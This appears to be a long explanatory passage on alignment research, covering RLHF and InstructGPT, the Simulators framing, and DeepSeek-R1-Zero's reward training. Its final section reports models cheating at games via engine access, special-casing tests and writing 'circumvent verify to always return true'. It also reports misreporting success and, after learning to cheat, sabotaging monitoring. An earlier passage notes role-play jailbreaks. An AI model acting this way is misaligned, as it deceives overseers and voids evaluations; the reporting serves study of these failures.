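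Jan Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in 2021, where he became head of alignment. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he recalls that training RL agents from scratch in a wide range of games had once seemed to be the path to general AI. In the interview *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), he gives the example of Universe, a collection of games and other software environments. An agent could have become very capable there without learning much about language, morality or what people care about.

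Aligning such an agent would have taken a lot of work. Its training would have aimed it at a simple score, such as winning or surviving, so somebody would have had to write a better objective from scratch. They would probably also have had to teach the agent how human society works so that it could understand that objective. Leike argues that language models come "preloaded" with much of this knowledge, and that pretraining doesn't turn them into agents with goals of their own. They are also surprisingly easy to train to behave better.

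His other main reason was that the early alignment methods had worked. In 2017, he, Christiano and Dario Amodei trained RL agents on people's comparisons of the agents' behaviour instead of on a game's score. Leike had thought they probably wouldn't get this working well in the time they had. But in many Atari games, the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the real score.

By July 2023, Leike put the chance that some version of OpenAI's plan for aligning superintelligence would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier, he told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The plan was to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it was trustworthy, and have it work on aligning superintelligence. Leike reassessed his optimism in 2026, but he had already qualified it heavily in 2022. He wrote then that researchers were playing on "easy mode" because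 current systems weren't smarter than people, and that success there didn't guarantee success later.

The plan assumed that people can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it. Leike pointed out that spectators can tell who won a game they couldn't have played well themselves. He also noted that judging may not be easier when something is designed to mislead the judge, citing the exploits against superhuman Go programs as an example.

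### InstructGPT: steering with a modest amount of feedback

Leike's best evidence was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers in this set.
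2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and these rankings trained the reward model, the network that predicts people's judgements.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model's scores as the reward for RL.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a contractor would prefer answer A to answer B:

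P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this comes to about 73%. Elo ratings convert a difference in strength into an expected result in much the same way.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Leike wrote that even a gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in model size would have amazed him. By his count, the training used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have graded every episode by hand. AlphaGo Zero played about 16 times that many games in its three-day run. InstructGPT needed so little of this training because it had learned most of its abilities in pretraining.

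Part of the gap arose because GPT-3 was poorly suited to the task. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples of good answers, the rate at which InstructGPT was preferred fell from 85% to 71%. Leike has also said that a system trained on human preferences will naturally score better when judged by them. But contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, and some of the gains weren't a matter of taste. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could also follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although the training data contained very little of either.

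The preferences came from a small group. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors and themselves, and don't claim to have captured human values in general.

### How hard the reward pulls

InstructGPT did learn from a reward, so it bears directly on the single-goal intuition. However, the researchers limited how far RL could move the model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when its answers became too different from those it would have given after the imitation step. If training with such a penalty ran to its ideal end point, the model would give each answer y a probability proportional to

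π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before RL and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The model would originally have given A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and A scores one point higher. With β = 1, A's share rises to about 40%, so the model still behaves largely as it did before. With β = 0.1, A's share is 99.98%.

A strong penalty therefore produces a text predictor that leans towards what people like, and weakening the penalty moves the result closer to a reward maximizer. OpenAI and other developers used weak penalties, but they stopped training long before their models came close to maximizing the reward.

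Even this amount of RL had some of the effects that the single-goal intuition predicts. Leike told Filan that InstructGPT, when asked for a joke, told one of about five. RL had narrowed AlphaGo's choice of moves in a similar way. InstructGPT also got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and French translation, because the reward didn't measure these skills. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the RL stage.

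### A predictor that can play many characters

Earlier writers on alignment had mostly pictured AI as an agent with goals, a genie that carries out commands, or an oracle that answers questions. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that a model trained purely to predict text is none of these. It calls the model a simulator and calls the characters in its text simulacra.

A language model writing a story might have a thief plan an escape and a detective work out how to prevent it. Both plans may be clever, but the same network produced them, so it makes little sense to ask which outcome the network is trying to bring about. If the scene ends, both characters disappear, and nothing in the training leads the network to keep either of them going. With AlphaZero, there was no such distinction between the program and the player.

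janus generalizes this into the *prediction orthogonality thesis*: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. Better prediction doesn't have to mean more goal-directed characters, since a good predictor of people will also predict their bad decisions.

The network could still have a goal of its own, namely to predict text well. If so, janus says, one would expect it to make its future text easier to predict, to improve itself and to resist being switched off. But it gets no practice at any of this during pretraining, when it only assigns probabilities to what comes next in existing text. It never writes something and receives a reward based on the consequences.

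The loss also favors probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. If a certain kind of sentence continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, a model gets the lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. Giving "yes" 99% would raise the average loss to 1.39. A system rewarded only for correct guesses would do best by saying "yes" every time.

These are good reasons to think that pretraining alone doesn't produce anything like a paperclip maximizer, but they are less reassuring about the products people use. In InstructGPT's third step, the model writes answers and receives a reward for them, so janus's argument about the training no longer fully applies. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* (2023) adds that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, was no more advanced than earlier models and was mainly better at hiding how alien these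 models were. *Simulators* itself acknowledges that a simulated agent could do as much damage as any other agent if someone connected its output to the world.

### Yudkowsky: predicting people is harder than being one

In April 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* against the idea that a model trained on human text would level off at human ability. A web page might list numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The person who made the list could start with 89 and 97 and multiply them, but the model sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With large enough primes, no known method could factor the number fast enough. Similarly, a scientist reports the result of an experiment after doing it, while a model predicting the results section has to work out what happened.

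Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. This conclusion would revive something like the intuition that AI develops alien concepts, even for systems trained only on human examples.

His argument that prediction doesn't stop at human level is sound, and even critics accepted it. One reply on the Alignment Forum agreed with it but called other parts of his reasoning confused. A later reviewer objected that the post describes the training task and then draws a conclusion about the network, which is a separate matter.

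Christiano replied to Yudkowsky on the day of the post and agreed that models would think very differently from people in the limit. But he thought AI would transform the world well before then, and asked how models did their most useful thinking in the meantime. One can ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, or what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second prompt gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps of human reasoning. Christiano thought each approach had advantages, but that copying human steps was generally more useful.

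The chess probes give another reason to doubt that training on a different task implies learning different concepts, since AlphaZero learned many human concepts from a task that had nothing to do with people. Representing human concepts helps a language model much more directly, because people used those concepts to write the text it predicts. It may well have other concepts too, and by 2024 nobody had come close to a complete account of them.

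### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated alignment with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of how an AI might go wrong, partly because the broom's objective leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say. He thought MIRI should conclude from this that alignment was easier than it had expected.

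People on MIRI's side replied that MIRI had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and had thought the hard part was getting the AI to care about them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had said this, but argued that it had also treated a third problem as hard: writing down a function that measures how good an outcome is. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because anyone can ask it how good an outcome is and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

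Barnett is right that this is progress. But a function that works well for everyday questions may fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it, as KataGo's estimates failed against the adversary.

Soares conceded the narrower point that one possible reason to expect trouble wouldn't apply to language models. The reason was that an AI might develop with almost no exposure to humanity and find people completely foreign. He didn't remember anybody relying on this argument, though Leike's picture of RL agents trained in games comes close to it.

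Leike accepted that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. He told Filan that one could imagine a very competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it. ChatGPT at the time already showed a milder gap. It would refuse to help with a crime, then help after the user asked it to play a role. Leike said nobody knew why its training to refuse hadn't carried over to role play when its training to follow instructions had carried over to new languages.

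Human feedback may not close this gap, because people can reward only what they can see. In his 2023 interview with Wiblin, Leike said that an AI that wants to help and one that only pretends to would look exactly the same while people were watching. He also worried that a model trained this way might learn to avoid the mistakes people would notice rather than all the mistakes it can recognize. He didn't expect RLHF to work for systems whose output people could no longer evaluate.

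### The four intuitions in mid-2024

The intuition that weakened most was that training on reward always produces an agent that pursues one objective and ignores everything else. InstructGPT and its successors were trained partly on reward, yet they followed a wide range of instructions and usually took account of unstated wishes. This refutes the intuition as a general rule, but not the narrower claim that enough RL would produce such an agent, because these models had received relatively little RL and had started from human text.

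Several researchers expected more reinforcement learning (RL) to cause problems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that models trained with the methods of the time could learn to deceive people for higher reward and acquire goals that conflict with human interests. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to a longer essay, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast an eventual AI takeover if developers kept training stronger RL agents on human feedback and automated rewards, even if they tested for bad behaviour and trained it away. She added that people might become worried enough to change course.

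Many people expected AI systems that learn without human examples to form concepts alien to us, and some predicted from this that the first fairly general AI systems would have to be taught what people care about. Language models refuted that prediction. They didn't refute the intuition behind it, because they learn from human text. Better evidence against the intuition comes from probes that found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero.

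The unpredictability intuition was mostly untested, because it concerns optimizers stronger than people, and in 2024 an expert could usually follow a language model's answer and often improve on it. People were much worse at predicting which abilities the models would have. *Simulators* cites a 2016 Google paper on the limits of language modelling that discussed benefits such as fewer errors in speech recognition but didn't consider general intelligence. In 2023, Leike still thought it was very hard to predict the order in which skills would appear as models grew. Unexpected abilities are a different kind of surprise from Move 37, but they may matter more for safety, because developers need to know what to test for.

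The fast-ascent intuition had done badly as a forecast for general AI, since models were better than people at recalling facts while still poor at arithmetic. Leike also noted that a large pretraining run usually takes months. Even if an AI found a way to train its successor more efficiently, people would have months to study and use that AI before the successor was ready. But this delay comes from pretraining, and an RL stage that added a lot of ability to an existing model could be much shorter.

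All of these judgements depended on developers still getting most of a model's ability from human text. In December 2024, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argued that this was changing as companies turned to open-ended RL. Twenty months earlier, its author had described language models as a potentially safe path to human-level AI. The author now wrote that human-level intelligence was no longer an important threshold, because RL rewards a model for solving problems, not for resembling people.

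## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and o1: language models trained by reward to reason (2024–2025)

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Earlier models could also work through a problem in writing when asked, but OpenAI used large-scale RL to make o1 good at it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which learned to reason from reward without first imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek published its method, so R1-Zero is the better case for judging how far the lessons of Go apply to language models trained with a lot of RL.

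### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

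o1's accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computation for RL training, and also as the model used more computation on each problem. OpenAI's charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation by roughly the same factor.

OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, training problems or rewards it used for o1. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, partly for competitive reasons. The other reason was that OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it didn't train the reasoning to follow rules about what the model may say, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result.

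Outsiders had to guess at the rest. *o1 a technical primer* concludes that o1 has no separate search program like AlphaGo's. On this reading, the model searches within the text it writes, by trying an approach, finding a mistake and trying another, and RL made it better at this.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. This text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online.

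DeepSeek skipped the usual next step, training the model to imitate good answers, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. In a short prompt, DeepSeek told the model to reason first and then answer, but gave no advice on how to reason.

DeepSeek used verifiable rewards. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that long RL training against them leads to reward hacking.

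The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. GRPO then gives answer i an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every fragment of the right answers more likely and every fragment of the wrong ones less likely, including any good steps in a wrong answer.

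| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a correct answer when most of the others are wrong. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question.

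Two more terms control the size of each update. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each answer, GRPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one update would bring no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

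InstructGPT was trained with a similar penalty for moving away from the model that OpenAI had trained by imitation. R1-Zero's penalty tied it much less closely to human text, because DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but didn't keep it near its starting point.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. This comes to about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. R1-Zero's training took about eight days on 512 chips and would have cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices, excluding pretraining.

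Other developers soon adopted the method. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential". *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Better answers, longer reasoning and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

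Some of the AIME problems could have been in the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions, about six million in mathematics alone, but says this can't catch paraphrases. R1, which DeepSeek built with R1-Zero's help, later solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training data was collected, so memorization can't explain most of the result.

The model also began to write much more before answering, although nobody had rewarded length. Longer attempts let it check its work and change course. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

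Guo and colleagues give an example from partway through training, when the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, got an awkward fourth-degree equation, and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model had taught itself to rethink its approach.

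The training schedule suggests a less dramatic explanation for the sharpest change in the model's style, which came at about the time DeepSeek allowed longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

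The model may also have picked up this way of writing from its pretraining text. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1, so its training text could not have included the output of reasoning models. After RL it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version given ordinary instruction training. Qwen2-Math-7B could not have copied o1, but it may still have learned the habit from the human writing in its training text, since people also write "wait" when they notice a mistake.

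### What the reward left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of a solution. The base model had learned both languages, and the reward was the same whichever one the model used.

The model also got worse at following instructions. On a test that checks whether answers meet exact requirements, the base model scored 58.6% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. The same base model with conventional training scored 86.1%. R1-Zero's decline is what one would expect from the single-goal intuition, since the reward depended only on correct answers and a simple format. But R1-Zero kept most of its general knowledge, and neglecting an unrewarded skill is very different from pursuing a goal in the world.

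DeepSeek was also able to correct weaknesses in R1-Zero when it made R1. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of such examples before applying RL again. It also added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. Later training stages added writing tasks, general questions and a reward for helpfulness. R1 scored 83.3% on the instruction-following test.

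Making the model's reasoning more readable lowered some of its scores. In an experiment on a smaller model, the language reward slightly reduced scores on code. The first version of R1, trained only on the rewritten examples, solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples, and further training brought the final R1 to 79.8%. But on a Chinese mathematics competition, R1 scored only 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. AlphaGo Zero had also done better without human examples, but R1-Zero did so only on some tests.

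### R1-Zero compared with AlphaZero

The two programs share a reward for results and the absence of human demonstrations in the RL stage. They differ in nearly everything else.

| | AlphaZero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A network pretrained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text |
| Problems | Positions from its own games | A fixed collection of questions |
| Opponent | The current version of itself | None |
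| Search | MCTS | None; the model tries alternatives in its chain of thought |
| Judging unfinished work | A value estimate for every position | None; GRPO compares finished answers |
| Reward | The result under the rules of the game | A match with a reference answer, or passing tests |

Training a language model this way depends on pretraining. In early experiments, DeepSeek applied RL to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. These models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Only larger models improved substantially. Guo and colleagues explain that pretraining lets a model produce plausible solutions, which RL can then find and reinforce. A network with random parameters would write gibberish, so it would never earn a reward and would learn nothing. AlphaZero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner,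 even when both sides play badly.

DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo's search. It divided answers into steps and used MCTS, guided by a value model, to look for good continuations. It then trained the language model and the value model on the solutions and repeated the process. This didn't work well. A language model chooses each fragment of text from tens of thousands, far more options than a Go player has, and one answer may contain thousands of fragments. When DeepSeek capped the number of continuations, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

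The value model was also hard to train. A Go position contains, at least in principle, everything needed to judge who is ahead, but a half-finished solution is harder to judge because the model may go on to correct a mistake or abandon a promising start. Guo and colleagues found that search could help a trained model answer questions. They couldn't use it to improve the model repeatedly, as DeepMind had with AlphaGo Zero, though they don't claim that this is impossible.

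The fixed set of questions also limited training, because a question stops being useful once the model always answers it correctly. AlphaZero, by contrast, always faced an opponent of its own strength. DeepSeek's collection for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, as well as coding tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

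### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this limit. They used RL to train one language model both to invent programming problems and to solve them, and compared the approach to AlphaZero's self-play.

Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. For example, if the program sorts three numbers and returns the middle one, the model may have to predict the output for 7, 2 and 5, or find an input that gives 5, such as 5, 5 and 5. It may also have to write the program from a description and some examples. A computer runs the code to check that the problem is valid and the answer is correct, so nobody has to supply reference answers.

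The reward for inventing a problem depends on how often the model can solve it. The reward is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it always solves earns nothing. Problems that the model can only just solve earn the most, so the problems it invents should get harder as it improves.

The researchers began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model in this way raised its average score on standard tests of mathematics and code from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 questions from people, scored 48.6. The mathematics score rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code.

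This is the closest any of these language models came to AlphaZero's independence from human problems. It still began with a pretrained network, and people chose the programming language and the three types of problem. The gains depended heavily on the starting network. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from RL on human-written problems. Among the coding models, larger ones gained more. Even the best 7-billion-parameter version solved only 20% of the 2024 AIME, far from the superhuman strength AlphaZero reached from random play.

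### Does RL add ability or bring out what is there?

AlphaZero's skill at chess clearly came from RL, because the network had none before training. It is much harder to tell whether a language model's reasoning skill came from RL, and researchers disagree.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

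pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the RL-trained model can still solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell.

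Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems from a grade-school set, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions its RL-trained version wrote. The researchers concluded that RL had made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning. RL had narrowed AlphaGo's policy network in a similar way, which is probably why AlphaGo's search did better with the version trained only to imitate human moves.

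Yue and colleagues didn't test R1-Zero, which was far larger than their models, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result. A high pass@k score is also useful in practice only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. That is easy when code has to pass tests, but a student with 256 different answers and no answer key can't tell which one is right. Making the right answer come first most of the time is therefore a large practical gain, even if the base model could have produced it in one of many attempts.

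The researchers also didn't train a model by imitation to show what would count as new reasoning, but they did test an existing one. This small model, which had learned from R1's solutions, beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Its new abilities came from R1, a larger model, so the comparison doesn't show whether R1 gained them through RL or already had them after pretraining.

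*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) explains how RL might still create something new. It argues that training on problems the model can sometimes solve improves its simple skills, which it can then combine into solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would complete all 20 about 12% of the time.

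Whether this is a new ability depends on what counts as new. Every step was already present before training, but a test with 1,000 attempts would not have shown the complete solution. Random typing would also produce it given enough attempts, which Yue and colleagues acknowledge by restricting their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. A Go program playing random moves could also repeat a perfect game by chance, and nobody concludes from this that AlphaZero's training only brought out an ability the program already had.

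Both sides agree that RL needs some success to start from, because a model gets no reward for a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems, can take a model past the limits of its base model. The curriculum would partly replace AlphaZero's self-play opponent, which kept the difficulty close to AlphaZero's own level as it improved.

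The dispute also matters for the intuition that RL produces alien concepts. If RL mainly selects reasoning that the model learned in pretraining, that reasoning should stay fairly close to what people write. It could move further from human methods if RL can combine pieces of reasoning into long new sequences and then build on those, even though each piece began as something a person might have written.

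### Unpredictability and fast ascent return

In December 2024, Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on, and he called its data the fossil fuel of AI, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He expected systems that reason to come next, and said of such a system, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes."

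Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* illustrates Sutskever's claim with Move 37, but the example it quotes from him is that the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players. His reason, given in a transcript from CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, was that deep learning had so far mostly reproduced human intuition, the kind of judgement a person makes in a tenth of a second.

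Move 37 fits this account well, because AlphaGo's search chose it even though a network trained to imitate people rated it unlikely. A long chain of thought can similarly lead a language model to an answer different from its first guess.

But reasoning makes some things easier to predict. R1-Zero's base model solved about one in six AIME problems before RL and nearly four in five after it, so people could predict a correct answer with more confidence, even though the route to it became longer and stranger. Similarly, Yudkowsky could predict that AlphaGo would win without being able to predict its moves. This helps only when people know what a right answer looks like. A chain of thought also lets people read some of the model's working. AlphaGo had no equivalent, though later models' reasoning was sometimes odd enough to make this less useful.

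The expectation of rapid improvement returned in January 2025, when a commenter on an online forum argued that o1 was mainly valuable to OpenAI as a source of training data. Whenever o1 solved a hard problem after many false starts, OpenAI could remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model would start with better intuition, solve harder problems and produce better data. The commenter compared the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, o1's successor, to AlphaGo's rating curves, which had kept rising, but acknowledged that this kind of training might work only once.

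OpenAI hadn't said that it trained o3 this way, but DeepSeek documented one round of something similar. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions, mostly from a partly trained R1, and trained the base model on them and 200,000 other examples. AIME accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.1%. The data helped smaller models far more. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these examples solved 72.6% of AIME problems, while one that DeepSeek trained directly with RL solved 47.0%. A strong model's solutions can therefore be excellent training material, but a four-point gain from one round is weak evidence about whether the improvement would continue for hundreds of rounds, as it did in Go.

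Other participants in the discussion asked where the feedback would come from. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can test code or check a formal proof, but there is no comparable test for a summary of a book. One participant had noticed that o1 often reached the right answer to university competition problems through a faulty proof. Rewarding only the final answer would not discourage this. Guo and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They expect machines trained with RL to surpass people at tasks that a checker can score reliably, but they list writing among the tasks for which such a checker is hard to build.

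## Cheating and strange reasoning text in reward-trained models (2025–2026)

AlphaGo Zero had no way to cheat. It could only play legal moves or pass, and code that it couldn't alter decided who had won, so it could earn the reward only by winning. The closest case to cheating in Go was the first adversary trained against KataGo, which won legally but through a scoring rule that human players would have set aside.

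In coding and office work, a model can earn the reward without doing the job. For example, it can write a program that passes its tests by detecting them and returning the expected answers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives an example from freelance work, in which an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

An AI player can cheat even at Go if it has access to the computer that runs the game. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents winning positions in chess and Go and told them the match would test their playing ability. A file in the workspace showed how to get good moves from the opponent's engine. Grok 4.7 cheated in every game and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did.

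### How training can reward cheating

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, can teach a model to cheat. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding problem that is too hard for it. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes because the model wrote special cases for the tests. The model then becomes much more likely to cheat in this way, because GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when all the other attempts fail. The effect is therefore greatest on problems the model can't solve honestly. If the model hadn't cheated, all eight attempts would have failed and it would have learned nothing from the problem.

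Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI, quotes the reasoning of OpenAI models during training. One wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." The habit also survives training. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking in the newest models, including o3. Rogero reproduces METR's results for different versions of one prompt:

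| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The rates are all multiples of 5%, as they would be if METR ran each version 20 times. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences between the rates, including the surprising rise to 95%. But none of the additions came close to stopping the behaviour.

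Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. The coding company Cursor had an AI reviewer check the work of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a standard benchmark, and the reviewer judged that the model had looked up 63% of its successful solutions. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though their methods have become more elaborate. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions rather than tests and found severe misbehaviour, such as serious misreporting of success, in nearly 2% of them.

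### When cheating at code spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat on coding tasks can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study's design at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Anthropic's researchers first told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or by training it on made-up articles and blog posts. They then applied RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked, and tested the model on tasks unrelated to passing code tests. Models that had learned to cheat were much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero. The made-up articles had no such effect before RL, which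 suggests that the cheating itself was responsible.

RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, worked better. A model that cheats is then still following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for defying them. Rogero notes that researchers have a poor understanding of why this works and that later experiments found gaps in the method. Anthropic's researchers recommended using it alongside other defences.

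Golechha and colleagues tested whether the result depended on details of Anthropic's training that outsiders can't see. They used four open models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and left three loopholes in a set of programming-contest problems. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. When the models knew about the loopholes only from about 70,000 made-up documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

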